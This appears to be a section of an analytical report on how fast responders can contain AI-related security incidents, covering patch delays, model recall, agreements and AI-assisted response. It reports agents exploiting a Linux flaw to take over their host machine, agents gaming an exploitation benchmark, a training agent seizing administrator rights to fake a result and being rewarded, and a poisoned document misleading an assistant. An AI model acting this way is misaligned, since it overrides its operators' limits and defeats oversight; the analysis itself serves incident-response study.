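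Stopping a model that helps run essential services can itself be dangerous. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, list the time from detection to containment as one of five things an operator should check before relying on an AI system. They imagine an electricity company whose AI assistant gives unsafe advice because somebody has tampered with a document it consults. A hurried operator follows the advice, and other tools pick up the same false information. Switching off the assistant would not correct those tools, and the company has to keep the power on while it finds them.

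### Patches that nobody has installed

A response team can publish a patch within minutes of receiving it, but each organisation has to install it. Moore and colleagues report that most of the vulnerable machines stayed unpatched for sixteen days after the Code Red outbreak, and thousands were still unpatched six weeks later. Slammer was a worse case because Microsoft had released the patch in July 2002, six months before the worm appeared. Faster work by Microsoft or any CERT on the day of the outbreak would not have protected the 75,000 machines it infected.

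Organisations are still slow to repair security flaws. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that companies had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws it examined in devices that connect them to the Internet over the year, and that the median repair took 32 days. Attackers like these devices because anyone can reach them. Meanwhile, Google's security company Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

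The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different flaws. But a company that takes 32 days to install patches would have to work about six times as fast to finish before an attacker who needs five, and an earlier warning can provide only a small part of that speedup. In the PHP2Shell case of October 2026, the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaw came four days before the patch, and about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

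OpenAI had the same problem. On 19 July its agents noticed that the machine they were running on had a recent, publicly known Linux flaw. They fetched a published exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine.

Organizations can have good reasons to delay a patch. A hospital has to find out which machines need it, check that it does not break equipment, and find a time when that equipment can be switched off. Automatic updates remove most of this delay, but they also remove the hospital's chance to check the patch first. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A company can reduce the risks of both delay and faulty updates by updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later, although an attacker may target the remaining machines during those hours.

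Cryptography takes far longer to replace. In 2005 researchers published an attack on SHA-1, a mathematical function that websites used to prove their identity. The main browsers stopped accepting it for that purpose in 2017. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 call for a change on a similar scale. US federal agencies have until 2035 to make it. If the replacement takes nine years, telling everyone about the weaknesses a week sooner shortens the response by about 0.2 per cent. Money and staff for the replacement would save much more time.

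### Finding out why a model misbehaved

A programmer can often point to the line of code that let an intruder in. OpenAI's engineers found the flaws in their package server within days, but they needed weeks to explain why the agents had set out to exploit them. They searched records of millions of earlier training and testing runs for similar behaviour.

The search found several likely causes. ExploitGym contained 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them, perhaps because some were impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the board.

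Training had also rewarded this kind of persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site had no setting for it. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take over the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward, which made the model more likely to do something similar. OpenAI found that such behaviour had increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack.

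These explanations are plausible, but the records don't show how much each cause contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to train comparable models without the faulty exercises and see whether they still broke out, which would take more time and a great deal of computing. Even the agents' immediate motive remained in dispute, because OpenAI's August report still gave the explanation that METR rejected.

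A developer can reduce the risk before it has the full explanation. OpenAI tested its models with the standing instructions and software that its customers' versions use, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This stopgap is fast and inexpensive, but if an agent originally misbehaved in 10 per cent of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in a thousand. A developer that starts 10,000 runs should then expect about ten incidents.

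A lasting repair requires changing how the model is trained. OpenAI plans to remove more bad examples from its training data, reward safe behaviour more consistently, and set thresholds for pausing a training run. Changes to the earliest stage of training can help only models that have not yet gone through it. A developer with a misbehaving model has to either retrain it from a later stage or wait for the next model, and then test the result on situations the old model had not met.

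Developers can do some of this work before anything goes wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already prepare similar arguments. OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Even an imperfect document would list the developer's assumptions, and investigators could start by checking which one was wrong.

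### Models that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could at least withdraw the model behind most of the attack, because every copy was on machines it controlled, but finding every running version still took ten days. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version still running. It then moved the copies to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

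A developer that has published a model for download cannot carry out such a search. It can delete the files from its own site and ask others to do the same, which makes new copies harder to find. But people who already have the model can keep running it, pass it on, or train it further to remove its safeguards. They don't have to accept an improved version, and those who want the dangerous behaviour will refuse it, so no CERT can complete the last step of the response for them.

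Responders can then only protect the systems that the model might be used to attack, as they would against any other tool that criminals use. This may be enough against attacks on software, since each patch makes an old model less useful. It helps much less if a model provides knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon.

Permanence can also help defenders. Hugging Face finished its forensic work with a downloaded Chinese model because no company could switch the model off or refuse Hugging Face's requests. A blanket ban on downloadable models would take that option away. It would be more proportionate for a developer to offer a powerful model through its own servers for some months and watch for incidents before releasing the weights. During that time, the developer could still withdraw or repair the model for everyone.

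### Powers and agreements that take years

Some of what responders need takes longer to arrange than an incident lasts. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information took twenty months, whereas the first shutdowns in July came eight and a half days after the first data disclosure.

A standing team also cannot speed up the granting of legal powers. CISA could act within a day in the SolarWinds case because it already had the authority to give federal agencies orders. If officials had first had to ask Congress for it, the intruders would have kept their access in the meantime. Emergencies can speed up politics, as the 1988 worm did, but the first CERT still opened weeks after that worm was cleaned up and could only help with later incidents.

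The simulations in *Internet Quarantine* suggest seeking agreement from the largest networks first. When the 40 largest networks filtered traffic after two hours, a worm like Code Red reached less than 5 per cent of vulnerable machines. When three-quarters of all networks protected only their own customers, it reached more than 25 per cent. Filtering by the large networks worked better because most traffic passes through them. For AI agents, the comparable organisations would be the largest developers, which can stop their own models, and the cloud companies whose machines agents use. An agreement among a few dozen of these would probably be more useful than a looser one among thousands of companies.

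Trust has to exist beforehand as well. If a stranger calls an engineer at night and asks them to stop an experiment worth millions of dollars, the engineer has to consider that the caller may be a rival or a prankster. An engineer who has spoken to the caller's national CERT before and can call back on a known number can check in a minute. Otherwise they will probably wait for a manager. When the call is between an American and a Chinese developer, nobody may know which manager to ask.

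### How far AI can speed up the response

All of this may be too pessimistic. The old estimates of how long a step takes come from a period when people did nearly all the work, and AI can now do much of what responders do, as it did for Hugging Face and METR after the July break-in.

Writing patches has also become faster. In August 2025 DARPA, which had founded the first CERT, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software without human help. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and patched 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes on average. Models have improved a great deal since. But organisers know exactly what a planted flaw is, and a contest patch does not have to work with thousands of other programs. At PHP, people still wrote or reviewed every patch in 2026, and the repair for PHP2Shell took them weeks.

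Monitoring may help the most. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have given a day's warning of the break-in. In preliminary experiments, it also ran a reviewing model over records from the incident, and the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each experiment. If monitors work this well on new incidents, they will shorten the steps that took 97 per cent of the time in July. But OpenAI tested the model on an attack it already understood, and did not report how often the model would have raised a false alarm.

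AI might also help people who have no specialist to call. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026) surveys tools for police officers, who are often the first to reach the victim of a computer crime. An officer may have minutes to decide whether to switch off a computer, which can stop the damage but also erase decryption keys from its memory. Official advice on this conflicts. An AI assistant that looks things up in trusted documents can answer an officer's questions, which a printed checklist cannot do. In one set of simulated incidents, giving teams of AI agents this kind of lookup raised their success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points.

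The same assistants sometimes give wrong answers with complete confidence, and small changes in how an officer words a question can change the advice. Sleeba C and Nath found that existing tests do not measure how well these systems handle vague questions from beginners in the first hour. Mistakes do the most harm then, because the officer cannot recognise them and nobody can recover the lost evidence. For now, these assistants are safer for finding the right page of an approved procedure than for improvising a new procedure.

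Attackers have the same tools. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used product within weeks, and shared working methods with one another as soon as they had them. AI has also flooded maintainers, including PHP's, with false reports. It is hard to say which side gains more. Defenders have the advantage of searching their own code before they release it, but an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has not yet patched.

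Amdahl's law limits AI as much as a well-trained team, because speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others. Hugging Face used a model to process the logs in hours, but the company and OpenAI still took seven days after the intrusion ended to match their evidence, because neither had asked the other the right question. A computer could have answered it in seconds. If developers agreed in advance on who may ask, each could run a service that accepts a host name from a recognised response team, searches the developer's records and replies at any hour. Programming the service would take a few days, but reaching the agreement would probably take much longer.
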